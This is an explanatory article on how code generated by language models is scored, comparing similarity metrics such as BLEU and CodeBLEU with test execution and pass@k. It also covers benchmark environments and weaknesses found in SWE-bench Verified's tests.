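# Scoring generated code by similarity or by execution: cost, environments and the reliability of pass@k

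## How generated code is scored: references, tests and pass@k

Code generation is the automatic writing of computer programs. Large language models now do most of it, working from a prompt such as a description in English, a half-finished file or a bug report. To compare two models, researchers give both the same set of tasks, called a benchmark, and score the results. People can grade the output by hand, but *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) points out that this is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new version of a model, so a program usually computes the score.

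Programs that score generated code mostly work in one of two ways. Some compute a similarity score, which measures how closely the code resembles a reference solution written by a human for the same task, without running it. Others compute an execution-based score by running the code, usually against tests, which are short pieces of code that call it with known inputs and check the results. A newer option is the LLM judge, a language model that reads the code and decides whether it is correct. Many researchers accept that tests are better evidence of correctness but still avoid them, because real code often can't start without the right libraries, services or hardware.

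### What a task supplies

How generated code can be scored depends on what comes with the task. The simplest task is completing a line, as the autocomplete in a code editor does. A benchmark builder takes an existing file, cuts out a line or the end of one, and keeps the missing piece as the reference solution. This works for any file in any language and takes almost no effort, but it usually provides no tests.

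In the second kind of task, the model writes a whole function from its name, its inputs and a description. The best-known benchmark of this kind is HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) published together with OpenAI's code model Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. It has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a solution and tests (7.7 on average), so generated code can be scored by its similarity to the solution or by running the tests. Some benchmarks have no tests. One of the 14 that Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024) reviewed in *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* is CONCODE, a set of Java methods from the code-hosting site GitHub, which has none. Among benchmarks with tests, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code*, give averages from 1.1 per task, in a benchmark built around a little-known programming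 library, to 203.7, in one built from programming competitions.

The third kind of task is to change a repository, the collection of files that make up a software project. The model gets the project and a request, such as to fix a bug, and edits one or more files. If the task comes from the project's own history, the developers' change serves as the reference solution and the project's tests can check the result, but the tests are only useful to someone who can get the whole project running. Researchers call a task repository-level when its solution depends on other files in an existing project. That includes these changes as well as some line completions and functions.

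### Scores that compare texts

Suppose the task is a function that adds two numbers, and the reference solution is `return a + b`.

The strictest comparison is exact match, the share of outputs identical to the reference:

exact match = identical outputs ÷ all outputs

*CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) objects that exact match, which it calls "perfect accuracy", marks down every correct program that looks different from the reference. The differences can be trivial. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of `if (b)` and `if (b == true)`, which do the same thing whenever `b` is a Boolean.

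Edit similarity gives partial credit. It counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, and divides by the length of the longer text:

edit similarity = 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer text

BLEU came over from machine translation, where it dates from 2002. It works on tokens, the words and symbols of the language, and on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each run length from one to four, BLEU takes the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference; call these shares p₁ to p₄. A run that the output repeats earns credit only as often as the reference contains it, so writing `return` fifty times does not help. The general formula is BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ), and with the standard equal weights it comes to a geometric mean:

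BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the generated code is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/g) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and g is the length of the generated code. Without it, a model could get perfect precision by outputting a single token that appears in the reference.

Because BLEU multiplies the four shares, the score is zero if any one of them is zero. Evtikhiev and Sokolov describe an output that matches a seven-token reference except at the fourth token. It has no run of four matching tokens, so it scores zero. Various smoothing methods address this problem, so two BLEU implementations can give the same short program different scores. BLEU was also designed to score a whole test set at once. It adds up the matches over all tasks before dividing, so the result may differ from the average of the scores for single tasks.

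chrF does something similar with characters. It ignores spaces, takes all runs of one to six characters, and computes two averages over the six lengths. Precision, P, is the share of the output's runs that occur in the reference, and recall, R, is the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output.

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. Evtikhiev and Sokolov use β = 2, which favours recall, while Paul and colleagues give 1 as the common choice. Because chrF does not split code into tokens, it gives partial credit, about 0.38, when `userName` is compared with `username`, where BLEU would treat them as two unrelated words.

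Ren and colleagues designed CodeBLEU to make use of the fact that code, unlike prose, has a strict grammar. It is a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted BLEU + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match

(This β is unrelated to the one in chrF.) The first part is ordinary BLEU. Weighted BLEU compares only single tokens and gives the language's keywords, such as `int` or `return`, five times the weight of other tokens. For the syntax match, a parser turns both programs into syntax trees, which represent how the code is nested, such as an assignment inside a loop inside a function. CodeBLEU removes the leaves, which contain the names, and calculates the share of the reference's subtrees that also appear in the output. For the data-flow match, it builds a graph of each program showing which variables get their values from which others, renames the variables in order of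 appearance, and calculates the share of the reference's links that also appear in the output. This match is meant to catch errors such as computing a mean in `y` but returning `x`. In Ren and colleagues' example, code with such an error scores 95.47 out of 100 on BLEU and 100 on the syntax match, and only the data flow differs.

Another of their examples shows how the parts combine. The generated function converts its result to the wrong number type, uses a wrong variable name, writes a constant as `0.0` where the reference has `0`, and lacks a closing brace. It scores 75.43 on BLEU and 74.91 on weighted BLEU. It shares 13 of the reference's 21 subtrees (61.90) and two of its three data-flow links (66.67). With equal weights, its CodeBLEU score is 69.73 out of 100. That is lower than its BLEU score, as CodeBLEU's designers wanted, but still high for code that a compiler would reject for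 the missing brace alone. Ren and colleagues also compared several sets of weights against the grades of human programmers, and recommend 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Those weights would lower the function's score to about 66.5, so a CodeBLEU score means little without its weights.

Embedding similarity uses a neural network to turn each of the two texts into a long list of numbers, then measures how close the lists are.

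### What happens when the code runs

A program needs an environment to run: an operating system, the right version of the programming language, the libraries it calls, and any data and services it uses. A container is a packaged environment, commonly built with Docker, that is prepared once and can then be started on other machines without installing each component separately. HumanEval needs little more than Python, but a large repository can require many components in compatible versions.

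To run generated code, the evaluation script first starts a fresh container, then inserts the code where the task requires it: below the function's first line, into the gap in a file, or as a set of edits across a project. A language model may keep writing past the end of the function, so Chen and colleagues cut off the output as soon as the model begins a new function, class, comment, `if` or `print` at the left margin.

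Next the script runs the tests, under a time limit and in isolation. Generated code may contain an endless loop, which would hold up the whole evaluation if there were no time limit. Isolation protects the machine from code that nobody has read before it runs, and that may delete files or open network connections, by accident or because the model learned from malicious examples. Chen and colleagues therefore built a sandbox, a closed-off place to run untrusted programs. They judged ordinary containers insufficient because these can share resources with the host machine, and a malicious program might break out. Their sandbox used gVisor, which puts an imitation of the host's resources between the container and the real ones, and firewall rules that blocked every network connection except those needed to control the experiment.

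Then the script records a verdict and discards the container, so the next program starts from the same clean state. Kulal and colleagues count compilation errors, crashes and wrong output as failures, and in their experiments with C++, 88.7% of failures were compilation errors. Running out of time also counts as failure. Usually, a program is correct only if it passes every test. Some papers also report the average share of tests passed, which is steadier when a model solves almost nothing but gives credit to programs that do not work. Chen and colleagues avoid this average for their own results.

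Suppose two models try to write the earlier function that adds two numbers. One writes `return a - b`, which is wrong, and the other writes `return sum((a, b))`, which is unusual but correct. The wrong answer differs from the 12-character reference in one character, so its edit similarity is 1 − 1/12 = 0.92. The correct answer has 18 characters and is nine edits away from the reference, so its similarity is 1 − 9/18 = 0.50. If a test calls the function with 2 and 3 and expects 5, the first program fails because it returns −1, and the second passes.

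| Generated code | Exact match | Edit similarity | chrF (β = 2) | Test with 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return a - b` | no | 0.92 | 0.69 | fails |
| `return sum((a, b))` | no | 0.50 | 0.45 | passes |

Edit similarity and chrF both rank the wrong program first. Exact match rejects both programs, and BLEU without smoothing scores both zero because neither shares a run of four tokens with the reference. CodeBLEU's data-flow match would also miss the wrong sign, since the result still depends on the same two variables. This is a deliberately stark toy example, and experiments are needed to measure how often similarity misleads on realistic code. Testing can also miss the error, since `return a - b` would have passed if the inputs had been 7 and 0.

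### From one verdict to pass@k

One pass or fail result is little evidence of a model's ability, because a model given the same task twice will often write two different programs. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) list this variation first among the reasons such studies are hard to reproduce. The standard remedy is to sample several programs per task and report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests, averaged over tasks.

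The idea goes back to Kulal and colleagues, who wanted to translate pseudocode, an informal line-by-line description of a program, into working C++. Their system generated many candidate translations for each line and searched through the combinations, starting with the most probable. Each trial compiled one program and ran it on a set of public tests. The system then submitted a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests not used in the search. They reported the "success rate at B", the fraction of tasks solved within B trials. With 100 trials it was 44.7%, compared with roughly a quarter for the single most probable translation.

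Chen and colleagues adopted this measure under the name pass@k, but made the k attempts independent random samples from a model rather than the successive steps of a search, as they were for Kulal and colleagues. A task counts as solved if any of the k passes. Drawing k programs per task and checking whether any passes gives a result that is correct on average but noisy, since each task contributes only a yes or no. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of programs per task (200 in their paper), count the c that pass, and use these counts to estimate the chance that at least one of k programs would pass.

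The working out is a matter of counting. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k programs from the n in hand. A pick fails only if all k programs come from the n − c that failed, and there are C(n − c, k) such picks. The share of picks with at least one success is therefore:

pass@k for one task = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

If fewer than k programs failed, every pick of k programs includes at least one that passed, so the task's pass@k is 1. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

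If c = 3 of n = 10 samples pass, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five programs and C(7, 5) = 21 ways to pick five failures, so the pass@5 estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

If 3 of 10 sampled programs pass, the chance that five drawn without replacement all fail is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 1/12, so pass@5 is 11/12, or about 0.917. The plug-in formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives a lower value. It puts the chance of five failures at 0.7⁵ = 0.168 and pass@5 at 0.832, because it assumes each program is put back before the next is drawn, so the same failure can be drawn several times.

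The plug-in value of 0.832 is the worse estimate, even though it would be correct if the model's true chance of success on this task were exactly 0.3. The true chance is unknown, and c varies from one batch of ten to the next. Pass@5 rises steeply when successes are rare and flattens out as they become common, so an unlucky batch lowers the plug-in value by more than a lucky batch raises it. If the true chance is 0.3, the plug-in formula averages about 0.760 over many batches of ten, while the counting formula averages the correct 0.832.

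Let p be the true chance that one sample passes. Any particular group of k samples has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures. The fraction C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k) is the share of all possible groups of k that contain only failures. Because each group has the same probability of this, the expected value of the share is also (1 − p)^k, even though the groups overlap. The estimator is 1 minus this share, so its expected value is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k for any n of at least k, which makes it unbiased. Chen and colleagues prove the same thing with binomial algebra.

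The counting formula allows fair comparison between papers that draw different numbers of samples. Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in formula still underestimates pass@k when n is more than five times k, and that its results can improve simply because n is larger. With the counting formula, a smaller n makes the estimate noisier but does not push it down. Sample counts do differ. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the evaluation of StarCoder used 200 samples per task for openly available models and 20 for models behind a paid interface. When n is very large compared with k, the choice of formula hardly matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches the counting formula, but its example of 50 passes out of 200 gives a pass@10 of about 0.94, which is the plug-in value (0.944) rather than the counting formula's 0.948.

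The binomial coefficients become very large at realistic sample sizes. C(200, 100), for example, has 59 digits. Software therefore multiplies k fractions, (n − c)/n, (n − c − 1)/(n − 1) and so on, and subtracts the product from 1.

Pass@k must be computed for each task before averaging over tasks, because tasks differ so much in difficulty. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, for an average pass@1 of 0.36. With ten samples, the chances of solving them rise to nearly 1, 0.84 and 0.05. With a hundred, the first two are almost certain to be solved and the third has a chance of 0.39, for an average of about 0.80. A model can thus have a high pass@100 even if it almost never solves many of the problems in one try. The 12-billion-parameter Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and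 70.2% with a hundred.

Pass@1 and pass@100 may be measured at different temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and more randomness means more varied programs. That variety helps when only one of a hundred programs has to work, but hurts when there is only one attempt. For a mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

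For any k above 1, pass@k is also a good measure of usefulness only if someone can tell which of the k programs is correct. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex that had extra training on correct functions. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one of 100 samples passed the tests. When they instead picked the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token, without consulting the tests, that sample passed for 44.5% of the problems. A programmer who has no tests to sort the samples with should expect a success rate closer to 44.5%.

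## The case for similarity scores when code is hard to run

Researchers who score generated code by similarity argue that they can do so where nobody can run tests, and that benchmarks made only of runnable code cover too narrow a range of programming. They rarely claim that similarity is the best way to tell whether code works. Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, call execution-based benchmarks "highly reliable and accurate" but object that they cover only well-defined algorithmic and data science problems.

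Similarity scoring is most settled in code completion, where two benchmarks from 2023 set the pattern. *RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2023) tests how well a model predicts the next line of a Python or Java file. Its test cases come from 1,669 GitHub repositories created between February and August 2023, and the next-line task alone has 120,000 of them. *CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests how well a model completes a statement, using 9,928 statements that each depend on another file in the same project. Ding, Wang and colleagues found these statements without running the projects. A script replaced whatever a file imports from its own project with an empty class, and a code checker then reported the names that no longer had a definition. Each of those names marks a place where the model needs to know another file. The method worked for 1,002 repositories in Python, Java,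 TypeScript and C#.

Both benchmarks use exact match and edit similarity. CrossCodeEval adds identifier match, which compares only the names of variables, functions and classes in the output and the reference. In one example, a programmer is testing a class with a method called `camel_to_snake`. Given only the current file, the model CodeGen generated a call to `convert_camel_to_snake`, which does not exist. The two names have an edit similarity of 0.64, but an exact comparison of identifiers rejects the generated name, as would running the code.

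Similarity is still the usual measure in completion research. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the report on a family of code models, gives its CrossCodeEval results as edit similarity and identifier match. *Better Call Grep* (2026), which lets a model search a repository with a text-search command, uses the same kinds of score, and *CARET* (2026) takes exact match on the first generated line as its main result. Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026), in *Green AI*, cite a literature review that found five metrics to be the most common for completion, none of which involves running code: edit similarity, exact match, BLEU and two measures of how high the right answer ranks in a list of suggestions.

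Hu, Niu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 291 benchmarks in *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* and call pass@k the de facto standard for correctness in code generation. They label 11 of the code-generation benchmarks as repository-level, and ten of those have an execution-based score.

Papers often give precedent as their only reason for using similarity scores. Liu, Xu and McAuley write that they follow previous work, and *Better Call Grep* follows CrossCodeEval. A shared score lets readers compare new results with old ones, which is partly why Alizadeh and colleagues keep RepoBench's metrics. But precedent doesn't explain why the first researchers chose similarity, or show whether they chose well.

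### Lines that no test reaches

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) give the fullest set of reasons in *M2RC-Eval*, a completion benchmark with 9,000 test cases in 18 languages. In an appendix, they suggest three reasons why CrossCodeEval and RepoBench only compare texts: tests are hard to produce for every position where a completion might start, every repository needs its own environment, and the benchmarks that do have tests cover simpler tasks, such as single files and function bodies. They offer these as hypotheses about the field, and they admit that their own similarity scores may not reflect the models' performance well.

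The lack of tests is the hardest of these problems to get around, and even a perfect container doesn't solve it. A hidden line serves as its own reference solution, but someone has to know what the code should do to write a test for it. *Excision Score* (2025), which proposes a new similarity measure for code edits, also argues that extensive tests can be harder to obtain than reference solutions, so similarity persists as a low-effort proxy.

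Liu, Deng and colleagues add that a single line often does not make an executable function. That is true of the line alone, but the benchmark builder has the rest of the file and can insert the generated line into the gap. CrossCodeEval stores the code that follows each gap. The remaining problem is test coverage, because tests that never execute the line will pass almost anything the model writes there.

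Once put back into the function, a sensible line can also fail the test because it uses a different variable name, just as it would fail exact match. Suppose the hidden line is `total = a + b` and the next one is `return total`. A model that sees only the code above the gap may reasonably write `result = a + b`, and the function will crash because `total` does not exist.

Some languages are hard to test by execution. M2RC-Eval covers 18 languages, including HTML, which describes web pages and has no functions for a unit test to call. Similarity scores compare text, so they work for HTML as they do for any other language.

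The complaint that benchmarks with tests are too simple has become somewhat weaker since 2024, because researchers can now choose among several that test functions inside real repositories. Benchmarks with tests still cover single lines of code less well. A paper can also report both kinds of score. *RepoShapley* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which code from other files to show a model, reports exact match, edit similarity and unit test results.

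### Tests that need a working project

Where tests do exist, researchers mainly complain about setup. Liu, Deng and colleagues point out that repositories need different software packages and hardware. Ding, Kumar and colleagues call running real codebases "prohibitively expensive", because each project needs a different setup and the computation required is potentially unbounded. *Next Edit Prediction* (2025), a benchmark in which a model predicts a programmer's next change from recent ones, cites complex dependencies and build configurations, and uses three match scores and an LLM judge instead of running the code. Researchers' own code can be hard to run too. Ding, Wang and colleagues could not get the published code of an earlier completion system to work from the instructions, and wrote their own version.

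Alizadeh and colleagues used both execution and similarity in a study of how much energy 25 openly available models use for code completion. McEval consists of small, self-contained problems and comes with a Docker container that has everything installed, so they ran the tests for 1,038 problems in Python, Java and Rust and reported pass@1. RepoBench has no comparable container. To run its lines, they would have had to resolve each repository's dependencies and build complete systems, which they say would have substantially limited the study's scale and reproducibility. They scored its 2,100 problems by exact match and edit similarity instead. This suggests that much of the preference for similarity would disappear if more benchmarks came with containers.

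Somebody still has to build those containers, and the work grows with the number of repositories. DevEval, a benchmark with tests, has 1,825 tasks from 115 repositories, so each environment serves about 16 tasks. CrossCodeEval has about ten tasks per repository. M2RC-Eval has only about one and a half, drawn from 5,993 repositories, so running it would take thousands of environments in 18 languages. Taking more tasks from fewer projects would reduce that number, but the results would then depend more on the peculiarities of those projects. REPOCOD, an execution-based benchmark in Hu, Niu and colleagues' review, has 980 functions from just 11 projects. The best argument from scale is probably that similarity scoring allows a much wider sample of software for the same effort.

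Scoring by execution also takes computing time. *YABLoCo* (2025), a benchmark of functions in large repositories, uses one Docker image per repository and ten generated candidates for each function. A candidate must pass all the repository's tests, and the paper reports that computing pass@k took a long time. The total is still bounded, because a time limit caps every run.

Generated code can also be dangerous, so Chen and colleagues built a sandbox in which to run theirs. Neither Liu, Deng and colleagues nor Alizadeh and colleagues give safety as a reason for preferring similarity. In practice, the need for safety adds to the work of setting up an environment. Like the other setup problems, it is a reason to build and share better environments, with similarity scores as a stopgap until those exist.

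### InlineCoder and the tests it left unused

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *In Line with Context*, had tests available but chose not to score code with them. Their system, InlineCoder, helps a model write a function for an existing repository. The model first drafts the function. InlineCoder then pastes the draft into the code that calls it, to show how the rest of the project will use the result, and looks up existing functions that the draft seems to need. The model writes its final version with all this in the prompt. The researchers tried the system with three models on DevEval and on RepoExec, which has 355 Python functions. Both benchmarks come with tests, and the paper that introduced RepoExec calls it an "executable benchmark" in its title.

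They nevertheless reported only similarity scores: exact match, edit similarity, BLEU and identifier overlap. One reason was that repository-level tasks differ substantially from programming-contest problems in structure and dependencies. The other was that execution-based scores "fluctuate considerably across runs" in their own experiments. The same outputs often failed tests because of subtle environment problems unrelated to the model. They concluded that such fluctuations could make pass@k misleading or impossible to compare.

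The difference from contest problems is a good reason to design benchmarks like DevEval and RepoExec, but hardly a reason to ignore their tests. The fluctuation in scores is a more serious objection, because a score that changes while the code stays the same partly reflects something other than the code. Random sampling can't be the cause, since the complaint concerns identical outputs.

However, Hu, Zeng and colleagues give no figures for the fluctuation, such as how many tasks changed verdict or how far pass@k moved, and they don't say whether a missing library, a time limit or a flaky test caused it. A reader therefore can't tell whether the noise was large enough to hide the difference between InlineCoder and its rivals. An obvious check would be to run the reference solutions in the same environment, drop any task whose reference fails, and repeat the remaining tests several times, but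 they don't mention doing this.

*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026), published eight months later, reports pass@1 and pass@3 on DevEval and RepoExec, so other researchers were able to run both benchmarks. This doesn't prove that the scores were stable, but it suggests that InlineCoder's difficulty probably came from its setup rather than the benchmarks, so for now the difficulty is a reason to repair the environment.

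Hu, Zeng and colleagues could have defended their choice better by pointing to InlineCoder's purpose, which is to get a model to use the code that a repository already has. In one of their examples, the model's draft writes a depth-first search (a standard way of exploring a network) from scratch, although the repository contains a function for it called `dfs_paths`. Either version would pass the tests if it worked, but the one that calls `dfs_paths` scores higher on a comparison of names, provided that the reference calls it too. For this purpose, a similarity score would be worth reporting even alongside a perfectly stable pass@k. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* does this, reporting pass@k together with the share of the reference's dependencies that the generated code also uses.

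### What a text comparison adds

Alizadeh and colleagues make a similar argument about names in general. They expect a model working on RepoBench to follow the project's naming patterns, because it is given other files that show them. They concede that exact match and edit similarity may look too strict, since correct code can use different names. Their argument is convincing for functions and classes that the whole project shares, but weaker for a temporary variable inside one function, where the reference's name is only one of many good choices.

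Similarity scoring also works for completions that start at any point in the code. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) introduces a set of 999 Python statements, each cut at a random character because programmers may ask for a completion anywhere. The statements come from 93 repositories, all dating from 2024 or later. Once models may have trained on these repositories, anyone can repeat the procedure with newer ones without having to set up tests or containers.

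Fresh projects matter because a model can score well on exact match by reproducing code from its training data. *YABLoCo* treats a high exact match score as a sign that the model has memorised the original function. *CARET* uses the same score to measure success on CrossCodeEval, whose repositories date from 2023. Both readings can be right, because a short line may have only one natural form, while a model that reproduces a long function character for character was probably trained on it.

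Similarity scores are also quick to compute and repeatable. Any computer will get the same exact match and edit similarity values for a given output in a moment. Ding, Kumar and colleagues generated a million function bodies for each combination of model and temperature. If testing each one took ten seconds, a single machine would need about 116 days per combination. The model may write something different the next time, though, so a similarity score needs repeated samples as much as pass@k does.

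Ding, Kumar and colleagues also tested whether edit similarity, which doesn't require running the code, could substitute for pass@1, which does. For seven combinations of model size and temperature from the CodeGen family, they compared edit similarity on their own functions with pass@1 on HumanEval. From the weakest combination to the strongest, edit similarity rose from 56.47 to 72.07 out of 100 and pass@1 rose from 12.62% to 31.83%, and both scores ranked all seven in the same order. They conclude that edit similarity can serve as an alternative for comparing models, but their evidence covers only one family. The two scores also come from different tasks, so the comparison leaves open whether the more similar of two programs is also more likely to work.

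Similarity scores also give partial credit. Hu, Niu and colleagues criticise pass@k for overlooking partly correct code, and Alizadeh and colleagues argue that a programmer can often adapt code that is nearly right instead of starting from scratch, although they did not measure how much work this saves. Graded scores are also useful when a task is so hard that strict scores cluster near zero. Given only the current file as context, the largest StarCoder model reproduced 8.82% of CrossCodeEval's Python statements exactly, but its edit similarity was 61.08 out of 100, which leaves more room to distinguish between weak systems.

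Strict scores such as exact match can disagree with graded ones such as edit similarity. Ding, Wang and colleagues tested retrieval, which finds related code in other files and adds it to the prompt. On the TypeScript tasks, retrieval raised StarCoder's exact match from 6.35% to 8.31% but lowered its edit similarity from 51.22 to 44.87. Liu, Deng and colleagues found the same pattern for a smaller StarCoder model across their 18 languages, where exact match rose from 21.0% to 24.1% while edit similarity fell from 52.0 to 50.0. More completions were perfect, but the average completion was further from the reference, so whether retrieval appears to help depends on which score a researcher reports.

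## The case for running the code, and the weakness of the tests

The reference solution to a programming task is usually just one of many correct solutions. If a function has five local variables and each could sensibly have any of three names, the naming alone allows 3⁵ = 243 versions of the same program, before anyone swaps two independent lines or replaces a loop with a library call. Nobody can write enough reference solutions to cover every version. A single set of tests can accept them all, because it only checks what the function does when called.

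A wrong line of code can score higher on similarity than a correct one. *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from RepoBench. In the first, the generated line and the reference differ only in the name of a loop variable, `ip` or `image_path`. They do the same thing, but the generated line scores 85 out of 100 on edit similarity and 58.06 on CodeBLEU. In the second, a line that sets up part of a neural network has `1024 + 64` in one version and `1024 + 176` in the other. The generated line is wrong but scores 98 and 76.86. No pass mark on either metric would accept the correct line and reject the wrong one. Someone using the code needs the line that works, however little it resembles the reference, though two hand-picked examples can't show how often this problem occurs.

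Researchers who favour execution want scores to depend on what the code does when it runs. Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024) concede in *REPOEXEC* that benchmarks that don't run the code can gather a lot of data, but call them "inadequate for assessing the quality of the generated code".

### REPOCOD and RepoExec

Chen and colleagues made the case for execution in 2021 with small, self-contained problems. Two benchmarks from 2024 extended it to functions inside real Python projects. Liang and colleagues built REPOCOD with tests the projects' developers had already written, while Hai and colleagues had language models write new tests for RepoExec.

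Liang and colleagues started from popular projects and kept functions that had more than ten lines of documentation and that an existing test called, directly or through other functions. To find which tests mattered for each function, they replaced the function with a deliberate failure, reran all the project's tests and noted which ones changed from pass to fail. A generated function has to pass all of those tests, about 313 on average, and the evaluation can skip the rest. None of the ten models they tried exceeded 30% pass@1, at a time when models were already scoring above 90% on HumanEval. Newer models are far stronger, but the gap shows that a score on short, isolated problems was a poor predictor of performance inside a project.

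Relying on existing tests rules out most code. According to Hai and colleagues, DevEval had to discard over 99% of candidate functions because they lacked suitable tests. For RepoExec, Hai and colleagues set up each project's environment and had CodeLlama-13b write assertions, statements that a function call should give a particular result. They removed assertions that had syntax errors or never called the function, and ran the rest on the original code. If an assertion failed because the model had predicted the wrong result, a script replaced the prediction with the original function's output. They also ran each test ten times and dropped any whose results varied. A second model, GPT-3.5, then added unusual inputs, which raised the tests' average coverage, the share of the code they execute, from 92.46% to 96.25%. The finished benchmark has about 98 tests per function.

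The automatic correction makes it easy to produce many tests, but it treats whatever the original function does as correct. If the original has a bug, generated code must reproduce the bug to pass. The tests may also require arbitrary choices that the documentation never mentions, such as the order of items in a list. Developers' own tests are less prone to these problems because a person had some idea of what the function should do, but the developers usually wrote them with their own solution in mind.

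Hai and colleagues also found that execution can help models fix their code, because a failed run produces an error message. A low similarity score would show only that the code differed from a reference solution the models couldn't see. The researchers gave three models the error output from their failed attempts and asked them to fix the code. After three rounds, pass@1 had risen from 27.04% to 41.97% for GPT-3.5 and from 34.37% to 42.54% for WizardCoder, while CodeLlama-13b-Python stayed at 39.44%.

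Some models wrote working code that duplicated functions they had been given, which is the problem in InlineCoder's `dfs_paths` example. To account for this, RepoExec also scores the share of the supplied project functions and variables that the generated code uses.

### Paying for the environment once

Supporters of execution usually answer complaints about setup by saying that a benchmark's builder creates the environments once and everyone else downloads them. The best example is SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from issues (bug reports and other requests) in 12 Python projects on GitHub. The model receives the project and the issue and produces a patch, a set of edits, which hidden tests then check. Most entrants are agents, models that can read files and run commands by themselves. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024.

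In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) examined how old results on Verified would change if some of the tests were less strict. They took 2,186 failed patches that other teams had published and ran them in the benchmark's existing containers, without building any environments or rerunning any agents. Similarity scoring would have been just as easy, but it would only have measured how closely the patches resembled the developers' own.

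Sharing environments does not remove all the work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones that the research group has validated on its own infrastructure. A benchmark can also stop being useful, and then someone has to build a new one. And ready-made environments don't help a researcher who wants to study projects that nobody has packaged, such as most of the 5,993 repositories in M2RC-Eval. Sharing helps most when many teams test their models on the same tasks, which is the most common use of a benchmark. Each team then has little setup work to do, however much the first builder did.

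### What a pass proves

The more serious objection to execution is that passing tests is only evidence of correctness. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) notes that a test requires both an input and a judgement of whether the output is correct. Wrong programs can pass if the tests cover too few inputs, and correct programs can fail if the judgement is too strict.

The first weakness researchers noticed was that the tests used too few inputs. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, added tests to HumanEval, which has fewer than eight per problem, and to MBPP, another set of short Python problems. *Who Verifies the Builder?* reports that this substantially lowered measured correctness. The generated programs had not changed, so the original tests must have passed some incorrect ones.

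The same thing happens in large projects. Aggarwal and Hu's SWE-ABS added tests to SWE-bench Verified, some for code that the existing tests never reached and others to reject plausible but wrong patches that it had generated. The new tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 submissions changed rank. *SWE-Proof* (2026) searched for inputs on which a patch behaves differently from the developers' fix, and overturned 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test. That figure may somewhat overstate the errors, because a patch can differ from the developers' fix in behavior that the issue doesn't specify. It may also understate them, because the search can miss inputs that expose an error. Still, a pass on SWE-bench Verified seems to be wrong often enough to affect close comparisons.

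A benchmark can also leave out a whole type of requirement. For *Toward Secure Code Generation*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote separate functional and security tests for each of 255 Python tasks, averaging 3.63 and 4.66 per task. Strong models did substantially worse on the security tests. A benchmark with only the functional tests would have passed the insecure programs. In a smaller example from *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a patch breaks sorting when the caller asks for a particular order but passes the tests, which use only the default order.

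Sun, Barrett and Koyejo argue in *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* that no finite set of tests can separate correct code from merely plausible code. For example, a function that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion, and even REPOCOD's 313 tests would cover almost none of them. Tests do better in practice than this suggests, because a function that adds 2 and 3 correctly, and handles a few awkward cases, usually adds other numbers correctly too. The argument shows that tests can't guarantee correctness, but it gives no reason to prefer similarity scores, which don't involve running the program.

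### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's reasons for abandoning two benchmarks had more to do with tests that reject correct code. SWE-bench takes its tests from the pull request that originally resolved the issue. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, usually with tests that show it works. Those tests only had to confirm one solution, but the benchmark uses them to judge any solution a model writes.

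OpenAI knew about this risk when it created Verified. Three software experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and the company kept 500 that seemed fair. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaws they reported.

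They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Of the 138, 35.5% had tests that enforced implementation details the task never mentioned, which OpenAI called narrow tests. Another 18.8% had wide tests, which checked for extra functions the task did not request. The remaining 5.1% had assorted problems.

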